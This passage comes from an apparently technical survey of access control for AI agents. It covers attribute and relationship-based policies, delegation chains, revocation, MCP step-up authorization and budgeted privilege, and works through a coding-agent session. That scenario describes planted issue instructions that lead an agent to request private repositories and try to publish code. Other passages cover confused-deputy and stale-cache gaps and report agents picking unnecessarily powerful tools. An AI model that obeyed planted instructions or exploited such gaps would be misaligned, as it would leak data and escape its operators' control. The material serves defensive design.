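The 0% figure covers planted instructions in tool output and databases. For untrusted agents and confused deputies, Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark and relied on the smart-lock case. The AWS results don't test access control, because the benchmark simulates its tools and Ji and colleagues switched off labelling and enforcement. Those runs used about a third fewer tokens, which they attribute to the memory component. The rule checks averaged less than 0.006 seconds in the same runs.

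The false-positive rate comes from two blocked tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would avoid this, but anyone can edit most of its pages, so the new label would remove a real protection. They reported false positives only with the memory component off and each conversation condensed into one request, so the rate doesn't cover text carried over from earlier rounds, which is common in long coding sessions. With the memory on, average correctness on API-Bank was 68.29%, against 72.97% for the unprotected agent.

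SEAgent assumes that its tools come from a trusted supplier, that a single agent working alone can be trusted, and that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to. The last assumption doesn't cover the shortcuts that Cao and colleagues tested, since nobody planted them. SEAgent's labels are also fixed while the system runs, so a tool that returns safe text on one call and a stranger's comment on the next has the same label both times. Ji and colleagues defend fixed labels as predictable and easy to audit.

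Such broad rules could block work the coding agent needs to do during its hour. Suppose the operator labels the issue reader as external and unfiltered, and rates writing and deploying as at least moderately sensitive. If one request from the developer covers the whole hour, the agent reads the issues in the first ten minutes, and the first rule then blocks every later write and deployment. That removes 35 + 15 = 50 of the 125 permission-minutes the session needs. The agent can still read C, because the first two rules don't cover reading, the last two apply only to information from an unfiltered database or agent, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches. SEAgent would stop the attack only when the agent tried to copy the code elsewhere. Separate requests for each stage would help, unless the memory brought the issue text back. The operator could also change the rule from "deny"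 to "ask", but the developer would then have to judge whether each action was part of the fix or the leak.

### Tasks with a lifetime

Auth0, which sells identity software, and the network equipment maker Cisco are among those who object that ABAC does not represent tasks with a lifetime and that its policies become hard to understand. The first objection is true of the basic model, which evaluates attribute values at the moment of the request and does not define when a task starts or ends. If the developer goes home at minute 60 and the register still shows "release", R1 and R4 stay in force. The agent then holds two permissions it no longer needs, adding 120 permission-minutes of excess access every hour.

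But the model lets administrators choose their attributes, and a task can be one of them. Hu and colleagues mentioned a subject's "current tasking" as a possible attribute in 2014, and the current time is one of their standard environment conditions. If the register records an end time for task 417 and every rule adds "and the time is before the task's end", all four permissions lapse at minute 60 without anyone revoking them.

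The difficulty then lies with whoever sets the attribute values. Hu and colleagues say that organisations need processes to assure the quality of attributes such as current tasking, and that people should not be able to alter their own security clearance. By the same reasoning, an agent should not set its own stage, just as it should not activate its own roles. Two of the three stage changes in the session come from outside the agent, when the developer asks for the fix at minute 10 and when the project's tests pass at minute 45.

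The change at minute 30 is harder, because only the agent has discovered that the fault involves B. The operator's software could check whether A's dependency list includes B. It would have to use the version from before the session, because the agent can edit the current one. This check would confirm that A uses B, but not that the fault lies there. It would still be better evidence than the agent's own account, and a request for C would fail the check if A does not depend on C.

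What a wrong value can do depends on how the rules are written. If the policy names A and B, someone who controlled the stage could obtain any of the four permissions at the wrong time but could never reach C. The reusable version saves administrators from rewriting the policy, but because its rules take repository names from the register, it also gives more power to whoever maintains the register. Someone who could alter the register could enter C as the task's library.

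The complaint about opacity is harder to answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that ABAC may not suit "before the fact audit", which means finding out who has access before anyone requests it. To list everybody who can reach one object, its owner might have to simulate a request from every known subject. The coding agent's policy has four stages and six permissions, which make 24 cases, few enough to check by hand. Adding the release freeze, the session's level and the task's end time, each with two states, raises the number to 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 192. Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number, even if it adds only a few words to the policy.

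Access is even harder to predict when attributes change through use, because each decision then depends on what the agent has already done. Park and Sandhu compare the problem to safety analysis, which determines whether a right could ever leak to someone who should not have it. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting the scope of ABAC where an organisation needs to know in advance what access will be granted. Naming the repositories in the rules limits the scope for task 417. A reviewer can see from four lines that the agent will not be able to read C at any stage. In the reusable version, the reviewer would also have to examine the register and everyone who can change it.

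## Relationship-based access control and delegation

The reusable attribute policy depended on a register that linked each task to its repositories. Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) bases every decision on such links. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) cites work that traces the idea back to at least 2008. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known implementation of ReBAC, Google's global authorization system. Calendar, Drive and YouTube all use the system, and the paper reported that it held more than two trillion relationships.

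### Tuples, usersets and checks

Zanzibar stores each relationship as a relation tuple of the form `object#relation@user`. For example, `repository:A#owner@dev` records that the user "dev" owns repository A. The part after the @ can also be a userset, which is everyone who has a given relation to a given object. The tuple `repository:B#reader@group:platform#member` lets every member of the platform group read repository B. The tuples are the edges of a graph whose nodes are people, groups and resources.

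Every request then becomes a question about membership in a set:

Check(u, r, o) ⟺ u ∈ Users(o, r)

Here u is the requester, o is the object, and Users(o, r) is the set of users who have relation r to o. Zanzibar looks for a tuple that names either u or a userset containing u. Groups can contain other groups, so the search may follow several edges.

Administrators don't have to store every relationship, because they can write rules that derive some from others. A rule can add an object's owners to its readers, or look up the folder that contains a document and include that folder's readers. For the coding agent's repositories, where the "parent" is the organisation that holds them, a rule might be:

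can_read(o) = reader(o) ∪ owner(o) ∪ can_read(parent(o))

Rules can also intersect sets or subtract one from another, for example to exclude suspended users from the readers. Exclusion has the same weakness as the negative attribute rules that OASIS warns about, because a suspended user can still read if the "suspended" tuple is missing.

### The coding agent's hour as a graph

At the start of the session, the graph contains these tuples, in a simplified form of Zanzibar's notation:

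```
repository:A#owner@dev
repository:B#reader@group:platform#member
group:platform#member@dev
repository:C#owner@dev
environment:staging#deployer@dev

task:417#user@dev
task:417#agent@coder
repository:A#task_read@task:417
```

The first five describe what the developer may do. The last three record that task 417 belongs to the developer, that the agent "coder" works on it, and that it covers reading A. This layout follows OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, a guide from an open-source project based on Zanzibar's design. The guide treats the task as a requester in its own right and has the application check the user's access separately. The agent may read repository o on task t if three conditions hold:

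t ∈ task_read(o) and agent ∈ agent(t) and user(t) ∈ can_read(o)

At minute 5, the agent asks to read an issue in A.

1. The enforcement point reports the agent, the operation, the repository and the task number, which the host program supplies.
2. The decision point checks whether task 417 has the relation "task_read" to A. A tuple says so directly.
3. It checks whether "coder" is the agent on task 417, so that another agent cannot use the task's permissions. This is also a direct match.
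4. It looks up the task's user, "dev", and checks whether dev can read A. No "reader" tuple names dev, but the rule includes owners, and dev owns A.
5. All three conditions hold, so the decision point allows the request.

A request for B would fail at step 2 because no tuple connects B to the task, even though the developer can read B as a member of the platform group. The same applies to C, which the developer owns. When the work changes, the operator's software changes the edges:

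| Minute | Change | Agent's permissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Add the three task tuples | read A |
| 10 | Add `repository:A#task_write@task:417` | read A, write A |
| 30 | Add `repository:B#task_read@task:417` | read A, write A, read B |
| 45 | Remove the two tuples added at minutes 10 and 30; add `environment:staging#task_deploy@task:417` | read A, deploy |
| 60 | Remove every tuple that mentions task 417 | none |

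As with attribute rules, the agent holds exactly the 125 permission-minutes the session requires, and someone other than the agent must still confirm at minute 30 that the task involves B.

Giving the agent access to another repository takes only one new tuple in the graph, and that tuple gives no access to other agents. The agent's access depends on the developer's current access. If the developer left the platform group at minute 35, the agent would lose access to B at the next check, provided the decision point used current data.

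Derived relations can make an edge grant more access than it appears to. In OpenFGA's guide, a task with write permission on a project can edit every ticket in it. Suppose the operator used the same kind of inheritance for repositories and, at minute 30, gave the task read access to the whole organisation instead of to B. The agent could then read C for 15 minutes, which would raise the total only to 140 permission-minutes but could allow the planted instruction to succeed.

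ReBAC also makes it easier to find out in advance who has access, which is hard with attribute rules. Zanzibar's Expand operation follows the rules and returns the users and groups in a given set. An administrator could use a similar operation to list the tasks that can reach C before any agent requests it.

### Conditions on edges

A plain edge stays in force until somebody removes it. OpenFGA lets administrators attach a condition to an edge, such as:

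current_time < grant_time + grant_duration

The edge counts as present only while the condition is true. If the operator's software adds the edge to B at minute 30 with a 15-minute duration, the edge expires at minute 45 even if nobody removes it. The policy can require this condition on every such edge, which prevents anyone from granting permanent access by mistake.

Conditions add attributes to the graph, since they can also test a network address, a property of the resource or the number of calls so far, so decisions again depend on the sources of those attributes. OpenFGA combines values stored with the edge and values sent with the request, and the stored values take precedence. The agent therefore cannot extend its access to B by sending a longer duration. But the current time comes with the request, so the enforcement point must supply it, along with any count of earlier calls.

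The node an edge connects to also affects how long access lasts. OpenFGA's guide suggests connecting a tool to the session when a user chooses "allow this for this session", and to the agent when they choose "always allow this". If the developer chose "always allow this" for reading B at minute 30, the agent could still read B during later tasks, including any unrelated to the library.

### Stale copies of the graph

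Removing an edge has no effect on a decision point that uses an older copy of the graph. Large systems keep such copies because fetching the latest data for every check would be slow. Pang and colleagues call one consequence the "new enemy" problem. Suppose the operator's software removes the edge to B at minute 45, and two seconds later a colleague adds a confidential file to B. If the agent requests the file and the decision point uses a copy of the graph from before the removal, the agent can read a file it was never meant to access.

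Zanzibar addresses this with consistency tokens called zookies, which encode a timestamp:

1. When the colleague saves the file, the service that stores B asks Zanzibar whether the colleague may change it. Zanzibar checks the latest version of the graph and returns a zookie with its answer.
2. The service stores the zookie with the new content.
3. When the agent requests the file, the service sends the zookie with the check. Zanzibar must use a version of the graph at least as recent as the zookie, and every such version includes the removal.

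This works only if every change gets an earlier timestamp than any change it led to, even if different servers handled the two. Zanzibar gets this property from Spanner, Google's distributed database.

A zookie stored with content protects new content, but an old file in B has an old zookie, so a server with a stale copy of the graph could still let the agent read that file just after minute 45. To prevent this, the operator's software could keep the zookie that Zanzibar returns when it removes the edge, and send it with every later check for the task. These checks may be slower, because requests with zookies less than ten seconds old often need data from another region.

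AuthZed's SpiceDB has a counterpart to zookies, and AuthZed says its answers can be about five seconds out of date by default. OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* describes no such token, though the project is considering one. OpenFGA's caching is off by default, and an application that turns it on can still ask for individual checks to skip the cache. Auth0 FGA, a commercial service, has two layers of cache that each keep data for ten seconds, so it may continue to use a deleted tuple for up to 20 seconds after first reading it. Skipping the caches reduces the delay, but copying data between regions can still add some. For one permission, 20 seconds adds only a third of a permission-minute, but an agent could read many files in that time. Even if a check's answer is current, the agent may lose the permission before the operation takes effect.

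### Delegation and narrowing

An agent may pass part of its work to other agents, so a decision may depend on a chain of delegations that starts with a person. Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, which can be combined:

| Type | Limit | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | The agent may do whatever the developer may do, including reading C |
| Scoped | Certain actions or resources | The agent may only read A |
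| Conditional | Certain circumstances | The agent may act only from the company network |
| Depth-bounded | A maximum number of onward steps | The agent may use a testing agent, which may not delegate further |
| Temporal | A period of time | The delegation ends at minute 60 |
| Group | Approval by several people | Two of three maintainers must approve a deployment |

Relationship graphs support some of the six better than others. Depth limits need a separate relation for each step. Ibrahim and Li's model has no general way to count approvals, so a trusted component has to count them before it adds the edge.

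Each step in a chain should narrow the authority or leave it unchanged. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, defines an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the permission sets along its chain:

authority = P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ

P₀ is the person's set of permissions, and Pₖ is the last agent's. Suppose at minute 20 the coding agent, which can read and write A, starts a testing agent and mistakenly lists permission to read both A and C for it. The developer may read C, but the coding agent may not, so the testing agent can only read A.

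In OpenFGA's guide, a sub-agent either shares its parent's task or receives a new task with fewer permissions. The guide's model has no link between the two tasks that would keep the new one narrower, so the application has to enforce this. Ibrahim and Li require an agent to be within a suitable scope, such as a project or department. They don't define a general order for when one scope is narrower than another, because this depends on the field, and they leave its formal treatment to future work.

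### Adding agents to an existing policy

Most organisations already have rules for their employees, and Ibrahim and Li's overlay adds agents without rewriting them. For each permission, the new set of permitted requesters is:

new set = existing set ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents delegated by permitted people)

In their example, Bob may view a folder that belongs to the engineering scope. He delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has an active session in that scope. The agent can then view the folder until the hour ends or somebody removes the session from the scope.

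Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay leaves people's own permissions unchanged, and that an agent obtains a permission only if some person satisfies three conditions:

- The person has the permission under the original policy.
- A valid chain of delegations leads from the person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource.

An agent therefore loses the permission once no person satisfies all three conditions, for example because somebody removed an edge or a time limit expired. The proof assumes, among other things, that the existing rules fit the model and that the system treats agents and people as separate types.

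The third condition does not mention the person, which leaves a gap when users share an agent. Suppose Alice may read C and Bob may not, and both have delegated to the same agent. If Bob's session puts the agent in a scope that covers C, all three conditions hold for Alice, so the check would let the agent read C while it works for Bob. This is the confused deputy problem again. The rule for task 417 avoids it by checking the access of the task's user, and separate agent identities for Alice and Bob would also help.

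The overlay limits what prompt injection can achieve if every access goes through an enforcement point. Ibrahim and Li describe a planning agent that uses one agent to read documents and another to change code. A malicious document cannot give the reading agent permission to push code. But if the document's text reaches the planning agent, that agent might follow its instructions and delegate the push to the coding agent, and the resulting delegation chain would be valid.

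Ibrahim and Li measured how much the overlay slows checks in OpenFGA, using 13 artificial datasets modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the largest with about 786,000 tuples. The median check took under 7 milliseconds with the overlay, 1.00 to 1.32 times as long as without it. The mean rose by a factor of up to 2.20, which shows that some checks became much slower. Part of this increase may come from the test setup, because the runs with the overlay included one write for every four checks, while the runs without it included no writes. The tests also used only short delegation chains, with at most two steps after the first agent.

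### Revoking one link among several

When several agents delegate to the same specialist, withdrawing one delegation should not necessarily stop the specialist. Suppose a build agent and a release agent each delegate to a testing agent, which uses a log reader. If the build agent withdraws its delegation, the testing agent still has authority from the release agent. A system that revokes all authority downstream of the withdrawn delegation would stop both the testing agent and the log reader, which would also stop the release work.

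Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a precise rule for this case. Let G be the delegation graph, e the withdrawn link, and reach(G) the set of agents that some chain connects to a trusted starting point. The agents that should lose authority are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents for which every chain passed through e. In the example, the set is empty. If the release agent had never delegated to the testing agent, the set would contain the testing agent and the log reader, even if the log reader belonged to another company. A system that revokes only within its own organisation would miss a log reader at another company.

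When several links are withdrawn at once, their effects must be calculated together. Suppose the build agent and the release agent both withdraw their links to the testing agent. Calculating each withdrawal separately would not remove the testing agent, because the other link would still appear to be in place, so it would keep authority that nobody still grants. In 200 random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches they sampled.

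In further tests on workflows built with LangGraph, VERA kept a shared agent active in all 320 withdrawals where the agent had another source of authority, while revoking everything below the withdrawn link always stopped it. Both results follow from the definitions, so they confirm that the software works but provide little evidence of how often the problem occurs. In 28 open-source LangGraph applications, 31 of 47 extracted graphs had at least one node with several parents. This is some evidence of frequency, but the links in those graphs show how control passes between components and are not necessarily delegations.

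A system with one complete graph, such as Zanzibar, handles these cases correctly if its data are current, because each check looks for any remaining valid chain. VERA is designed for graphs spread across organisations. Each organisation signs the delegations it makes and a list of those its agents have accepted. A recipient can then verify a revocation without a central server and detect whether somebody left out a surviving link. Verification took about half a second for 2,000 agents, but it happens when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call.

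VERA's rule treats any one chain as enough to support a permission, so it does not cover a deployment that needs two approvals, where losing either should end the permission. The surviving chain may also permit less than the withdrawn one, so the calculation must treat each permission separately. If an operator withdraws a link because the testing agent has been compromised, the release agent's delegation does not justify keeping the testing agent running. Liu and colleagues recommend revoking the whole agent in such cases. They leave the delivery of revocations to other systems, although Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue working after its parent has changed the plan.

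### A design made for people

Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that Zanzibar and its descendants were designed for people who use static resources. In Tallam's view, they lack delegation from one agent to another, control over outputs that combine several sources, support for agents that make chains of decisions, and a way to handle permissions that change during a workflow.

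Google's figures support the point about static structures. At its peak, Zanzibar handled about 4.2 million checks and 25,000 writes per second, or 168 checks per write. The coding agent's hour involves 12 changes to the graph, each adding or removing one tuple, so the agent would have to make about 2,000 checks to match that ratio. Ibrahim and Li's test had only four checks per write, and the median times stayed low. This suggests that one computer can handle frequent changes, but the test did not involve copies of the graph around the world, which make stale answers harder to avoid.

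Delegation overlays address much of the remaining criticism. They represent agents separately from people and follow chains of delegation at each check, and conditions can end access partway through a task. Tallam's architecture paper therefore keeps Zanzibar-style systems as a base layer that determines what each person or agent may do, and adds a separate calculation for the delegation chain.

Outputs that combine sources remain a problem, because the system still checks each request separately. An operator could recreate the high-watermark rule by adding an edge to the task when the agent first reads something private, and barring tasks with that edge from writing to public repositories. That first read would then also require a write to the graph.

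## Just-in-time access: requesting more authority during a task

In the relationship graph, the operator's software added and removed edges as the coding agent's work changed. Just-in-time access standardizes such changes with a procedure that begins when the agent requests a permission it lacks. The procedure governs when to issue a permission, but the system still needs a way to decide whether to issue it. When the agent finds at minute 30 that it needs repository B, a role system would check whether the agent may activate a role with read access to B. An attribute rule could check whether A's dependency list includes B, and a relationship graph could check whether the developer can read B. The system could also ask the developer to decide.

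### From refusal to return

The agent's request for B would go through these steps:

1. The agent starts the session with a small baseline, read A. By minute 30 it also holds write A, which it requested at minute 10.
2. It tries to open a file in B. The enforcement point refuses and names the missing permission.
3. The host program sends a request for read B to the credential issuer, with the task number and the time the agent wants.
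4. The decision point applies its rules, and consults the developer if they require a person's approval.
5. The issuer creates a credential that permits reading B and nothing else.
6. The agent repeats the call with the new credential.
7. At minute 45, the agent or the host program returns the permission. If neither does, the credential should expire.

If every request were approved instantly and the agent returned every permission on time, the session would use 125 permission-minutes. But the agent has to request three permissions beyond its baseline (write A, read B and deploy). If each approval took two minutes, the agent would spend six minutes without a permission it needed and use only 119 permission-minutes. If the developer were away from minute 30 to minute 45, the agent could not finish the fix. Parkinson and colleagues expect such delays to lead users to approve broad increases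 in authority so that the work can continue.

Existing credentials can also limit how closely a grant fits the work. Parkinson and colleagues note that a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, can issue tokens for named repositories and permissions, but the tokens expire after one hour. Unless somebody revokes it earlier, a token for B issued at minute 30 would work until minute 90, adding 45 permission-minutes of excess.

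### Identity without authority

An agent can start with almost no permissions and request more only if the system can recognise it before it has any. *Surfing the AI Wave* (Simons, 2025) describes how Entra, Microsoft's identity service, gives each agent its own identity through Entra Agent ID, while administrators grant access separately through "access packages", which bundle permissions into one approval with a time limit.

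The separation is incomplete because administrators can also create agents from a template that defines their roles and permissions. Every agent created from the template inherits these, so an overly broad template gives all of them broad baseline permissions. Disabling the template shuts down all of these agents, which is a safety benefit.

Whether the issuer of a just-in-time grant has to narrow permissions or can add them depends on the token's subject. According to Microsoft's documentation, each token has one subject, which is the user when an agent requests the token on the user's behalf and the agent when it requests the token for itself. If the developer is the subject, the token draws on everything the developer may do, so the issuer has to narrow it. The coding agent has almost no permissions of its own, so when it is the subject, the issuer can start from those and add permission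 to read B.

### Step-up authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and it includes a procedure for requesting more authority, which it calls step-up authorization. It works with scopes, the named sets of permissions that a token carries. If the coding agent tried to read B with a token that covered only A, the tool server would send a reply like this:

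```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                  scope="repo_b:read"
```

The client, the part of the host program that talks to the tool server, reads the missing scope from the reply and asks the authorization server for a new token. The protocol lets the authorization server decide whether to ask the developer for consent. The client then repeats the call, and should give up after a few failures. The tool server's first refusal should list every scope the operation requires, so that one operation doesn't lead to a series of consent screens.

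The client also needs a rule for the scopes it already has. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a widely used client library that replaced the old scopes instead of adding to them. A client with permission to read employee records tried to change one. After the server refused, the client got a token with the write scope but lost the read scope. The next read failed, so the client exchanged the write scope for the read scope, and the browser kept opening for new approvals in an endless loop.

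Earlier guidance had expected the tool server to prevent this by listing the client's existing scopes in each refusal. Soormally objected that a server can determine what an operation requires but should not have to track which scopes each client has collected, and proposed that clients merge the scopes themselves. The release of 28 July 2026 adopted this proposal. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that clients should now keep the scopes they requested earlier, which matters for agents that need new privileges during long tasks.

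Merging fixes the loop, but the agent's authority then only grows. Suppose each scope matches one of the six permissions in the example session. The agent would hold one permission for the first 10 minutes, two for the next 20, three for the next 15 and four for the last 15, for a total of 10 + 40 + 45 + 60 = 155 permission-minutes. Of these, 30 are excess, because write A and read B stay on the token during the deployment, when they are no longer needed. To remove the excess, the host program would have to request a narrower token at minute 45 and discard the old one.

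Broad scopes cause a larger excess. If one scope covered reading all three repositories, another covered writing to A and B, and a third covered deploying, the total would be 30 + 100 + 75 + 90 = 295. The total under the three broad roles was lower, at 265, because there the agent dropped the Developer role at minute 45. The broad read scope would also let the agent read C from the first minute, so the planted instruction would not trigger a step-up request.

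The size of the baseline depends on the tool server too. If the server's first reply doesn't specify scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, this list is meant to contain only what basic use requires, but a server that publishes every scope it supports would give the agent all of them at the start. Tool servers that run on the developer's computer and exchange messages directly with the client should not use this procedure. They take credentials from their environment, such as a token in a settings file, and the agent can do whatever that token permits from the start.

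### Permission and presence

A successful step-up does not show that a person is present. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database with a scope its user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the server has no reason to refuse the call. In the coding agent's session, a deploy scope left over from an earlier task would let the deployment at minute 45 proceed without anyone seeing a request.

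A separate internet standard, RFC 9470, lets a server refuse a request because the user signed in too long ago and specify how recent the sign-in must be. WorkOS points out that the Model Context Protocol has not adopted this standard, so a tool server has no common way to ask for a fresh sign-in. Treating an old sign-in as a missing scope would make matters worse, because the client would respond by obtaining more authority.

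A person has to supply the confirmation through their own session because the agent cannot. Agents do not sign in interactively, so Microsoft lists multi-factor sign-in among the controls that did not apply to agent identities in early 2026.

MCP allows a tool server to pause a call and send the user to a web page. The server must check who opens the page, since an attacker could start a request and trick somebody else into completing it. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, recommends using such a page to collect a single-use approval for one user and one exact operation, including its arguments. Otherwise an agent could obtain approval for a harmless call and use it for a different one. The page should also require a fresh sign-in.

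### Temporary roles and Dynamic Permissions in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management already let administrators temporarily activate roles for which they were eligible. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended this to AI agents and to roles within applications, both as previews. In December, Microsoft (2026) made custom checks during role activation generally available. A company could use one to confirm that a project's tests have passed before anyone activates a role like Releaser. RBAC still determines which roles are available, and the just-in-time layer controls when they are active.

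Microsoft announced a more ambitious feature, Dynamic Permissions, in October in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) describes a design in which an agent starts with no authority, or the minimum necessary, and receives permissions for an approved task and its duration. Company policy can prevent the agent from gaining authority that its user lacks, and a person can approve high-impact actions. Permissions can shrink or end when the task changes as well as when it finishes, according to *MS Entra Dynamic Permissions For Detecting Excessive AI Agent Access* (Nair, 2026). *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) describes related controls that tighten access as an agent's risk rises.

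The preview that Bradley examined on 17 November offered much less. Its pages list identities with excessive permissions in supported business applications, and a switch turns on the removal of those permissions. The preview finds permissions that agents already have, whereas just-in-time access grants permissions only when an agent needs them. In Bradley's first tests, many resource types were unsupported, and some applications returned the status "Unable to check".

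The preview also lets administrators list pairs of roles that one identity must not hold together, such as creating invoices and approving payments. Bradley suggests giving the two jobs to two agents. This is static separation of duty, and if one person runs both agents, it has the weakness described earlier.

### Approval fatigue

Human approval works only while the person reads the requests. People who see many prompts tend to approve them without much thought, a problem called approval fatigue. The coding agent's three requests in an hour are manageable, but a developer supervising ten such agents would receive one every two minutes on average. A system that asked about every tool call would produce many more.

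Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, comes from John Hughes's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), an article about a way for users to skip such prompts. The high approval rate is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it, because most requests in ordinary work are legitimate and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too.

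Suppose 20 of 1,000 prompts were harmful and users refused 70. The approval rate would be 93% whether they refused all 20 harmful prompts or none of them. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know what share of harmful requests people approve and whether that share rises as prompts accumulate. The approval rate for one coding product may also differ from the rate for payments or medical records, where people may take more care.

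Parkinson and colleagues propose studies comparing separate prompts with batched prompts that explain the requests, measuring how often owners approve malicious requests and how long they take to decide. Rules that decide routine requests can reduce the number of prompts, as can methods that predict which permissions a task needs. A second language model could also review requests in place of the person, but Parkinson and colleagues cite research in which attackers subverted such monitors.

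### Elastic least privilege

Agents could also reduce the number of requests by choosing plans that require less authority. At present they often don't. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Their proposal, elastic least privilege, puts a price on authority and shows it to the agent before it chooses. It has four main parts:

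- The baseline is the authority an agent holds at rest, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most an agent may hold unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling forbids certain combinations, whatever the agent is willing to pay.
- The budget pays for authority above the baseline, minute by minute, and refills over time.

A 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, proposed charging risk tokens for access to intelligence documents. Later designers worried that budgeting would burden employees, who might also spend leftover credit before it expired. An agent doesn't tire of checking how much of its budget each call would use, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter it as it might an employee, so the issuer has to enforce the budget.

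In the main example, the ceiling forbids a session from combining three properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that can change things or send information out. As with the high-watermark rule, a session keeps each property even after the agent returns the permission that introduced it. The price then depends on how much of this combination the session already has:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), where s = 1/(1 − φ)

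Each w is the power of one permission above the baseline, using the weights given earlier: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Each h is a surcharge that starts at 1 and grows when the agent has made other requests recently. φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination's three properties that are present. With one property, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier s is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and s is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, but the issuer refuses such a request before applying the formula.

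Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent repairing a failing build in a public repository. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so s starts at 1.5. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, which raises s to 3 for both the read and write permissions.

| Plan | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read for 6 minutes, then read and write for 6, then release both | (6 × 1.5) + (6 × 14) | 93 |
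| Request reading and writing together for 20 minutes | 20 × 3 × (1 + 3) | 240 |

The price of 14 includes a surcharge of 2 for the second request. The cheaper plan also holds write access for only 6 minutes instead of 20. Most of the saving comes from releasing the permissions early. If the agent had requested both permissions at the outset but released them after 12 minutes, the total would have been 144, so early release accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved and reading before writing accounts for the other 51.

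In another example, an agent obeys an instruction planted in an issue. It requests access to one private repository per minute, and the surcharge and multiplier raise its total cost from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute by the eighth. The remaining budget is too small for the ninth, so the issuer refers the matter to the owner, who sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a task to summarise issues. The ceiling blocks both of the agent's attempts to publish the code, but the agent has access to each of the eight repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes before the budget runs out and it loses access to them all.

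The same rules could block the coding agent's legitimate fix. Suppose A is public and the agent starts with permission only to read it. Once the agent has read issues in A and obtained permission to write there, the session has two of the three properties. If B is private, granting the request at minute 30 would add the third, which the rules forbid, so the issuer would refuse it however much budget remained. Giving up write access to A first would not help, because the session would keep the property that access gave it. The high-watermark rule blocked the same fix, though at a later step. Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner approve an exception, or have a trusted process pass cleaned material to a separate session.

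If B is public, the session can go ahead. It would use (9 × 35) + (3 × 15) + (9 × 15) = 495 units of the example budget of 600, before surcharges and counting the deployment as a write. The agent would have to renew its write access to A at minute 30, because the example limits write access to 20 minutes at a time.

The envelope matters as much as the price. If the envelope included C, the planted instruction could make the agent obtain read access to C during the first ten minutes, when the session has only one of the three properties. The ceiling would prevent the agent from copying C into A, but would also refuse the legitimate request to write to A at minute 10. The attacker would not get the code but would still stop the repair. Leaving C out of the envelope protects the code and lets the repair proceed.

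Whatever the agent does, the authority it holds above its baseline over any period, weighted by power, cannot exceed the budget at the start plus refills and any extra credit the owner approves. For an hour that starts with 600 units and adds 5 each minute, the limit is 600 + (5 × 60) = 900 weighted permission-minutes, apart from any delay in revoking credentials. This limit holds only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that any metered budget gives the same limit, even without the multiplier and surcharge, which are meant to steer the agent towards plans that need less authority.

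Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether this steering works. Their figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the model's behaviour visible. An agent might ignore the prices, or spend so little that it fails to finish its task. They suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents that are only told to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget. If seeing prices were enough to change the agents' choices, companies could add them cheaply. If only the enforced budget had an effect, the benefit would come from the limit rather than from showing agents the prices.

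## Working out which permissions a task needs

The coding agent could reach 125 permission-minutes under all four models, but only if a person or system knew what each stage required. Even when the agent asked for a permission, someone still had to judge whether the task needed it.

### Authorization attached to tasks

In *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, Thomas and Sandhu (1997) proposed organising access control around tasks instead of around people and the objects they use. In their approach, permissions become active when a task reaches the step that needs them and inactive when it moves on. In a purchasing procedure, for example, the permission to pay an invoice might become active once somebody has approved the invoice, and lapse after the payment.

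Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, write the basic version for agents as a set of pairs. For a task t:

policy(t) = {(s, x) : s ∈ tools(t), x ∈ operations(t, s)}

Here tools(t) is the set of tools the task needs, and operations(t, s) is the set of things the agent has to do with tool s. The policy holds only while the task lasts. A traditional system looks up both sets in a prewritten table of known tasks, which has no entry for a task nobody foresaw. An entry for "repair a build" could list reading and writing the broken repository, but it couldn't list B, because the faulty library differs from one repair to the next.

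Newer methods replace the table with a trained classifier or a language model that works out the permissions from the user's request. They differ mainly in what other information they use and whether the permissions can change during the task.

### Predicting the full set at the start

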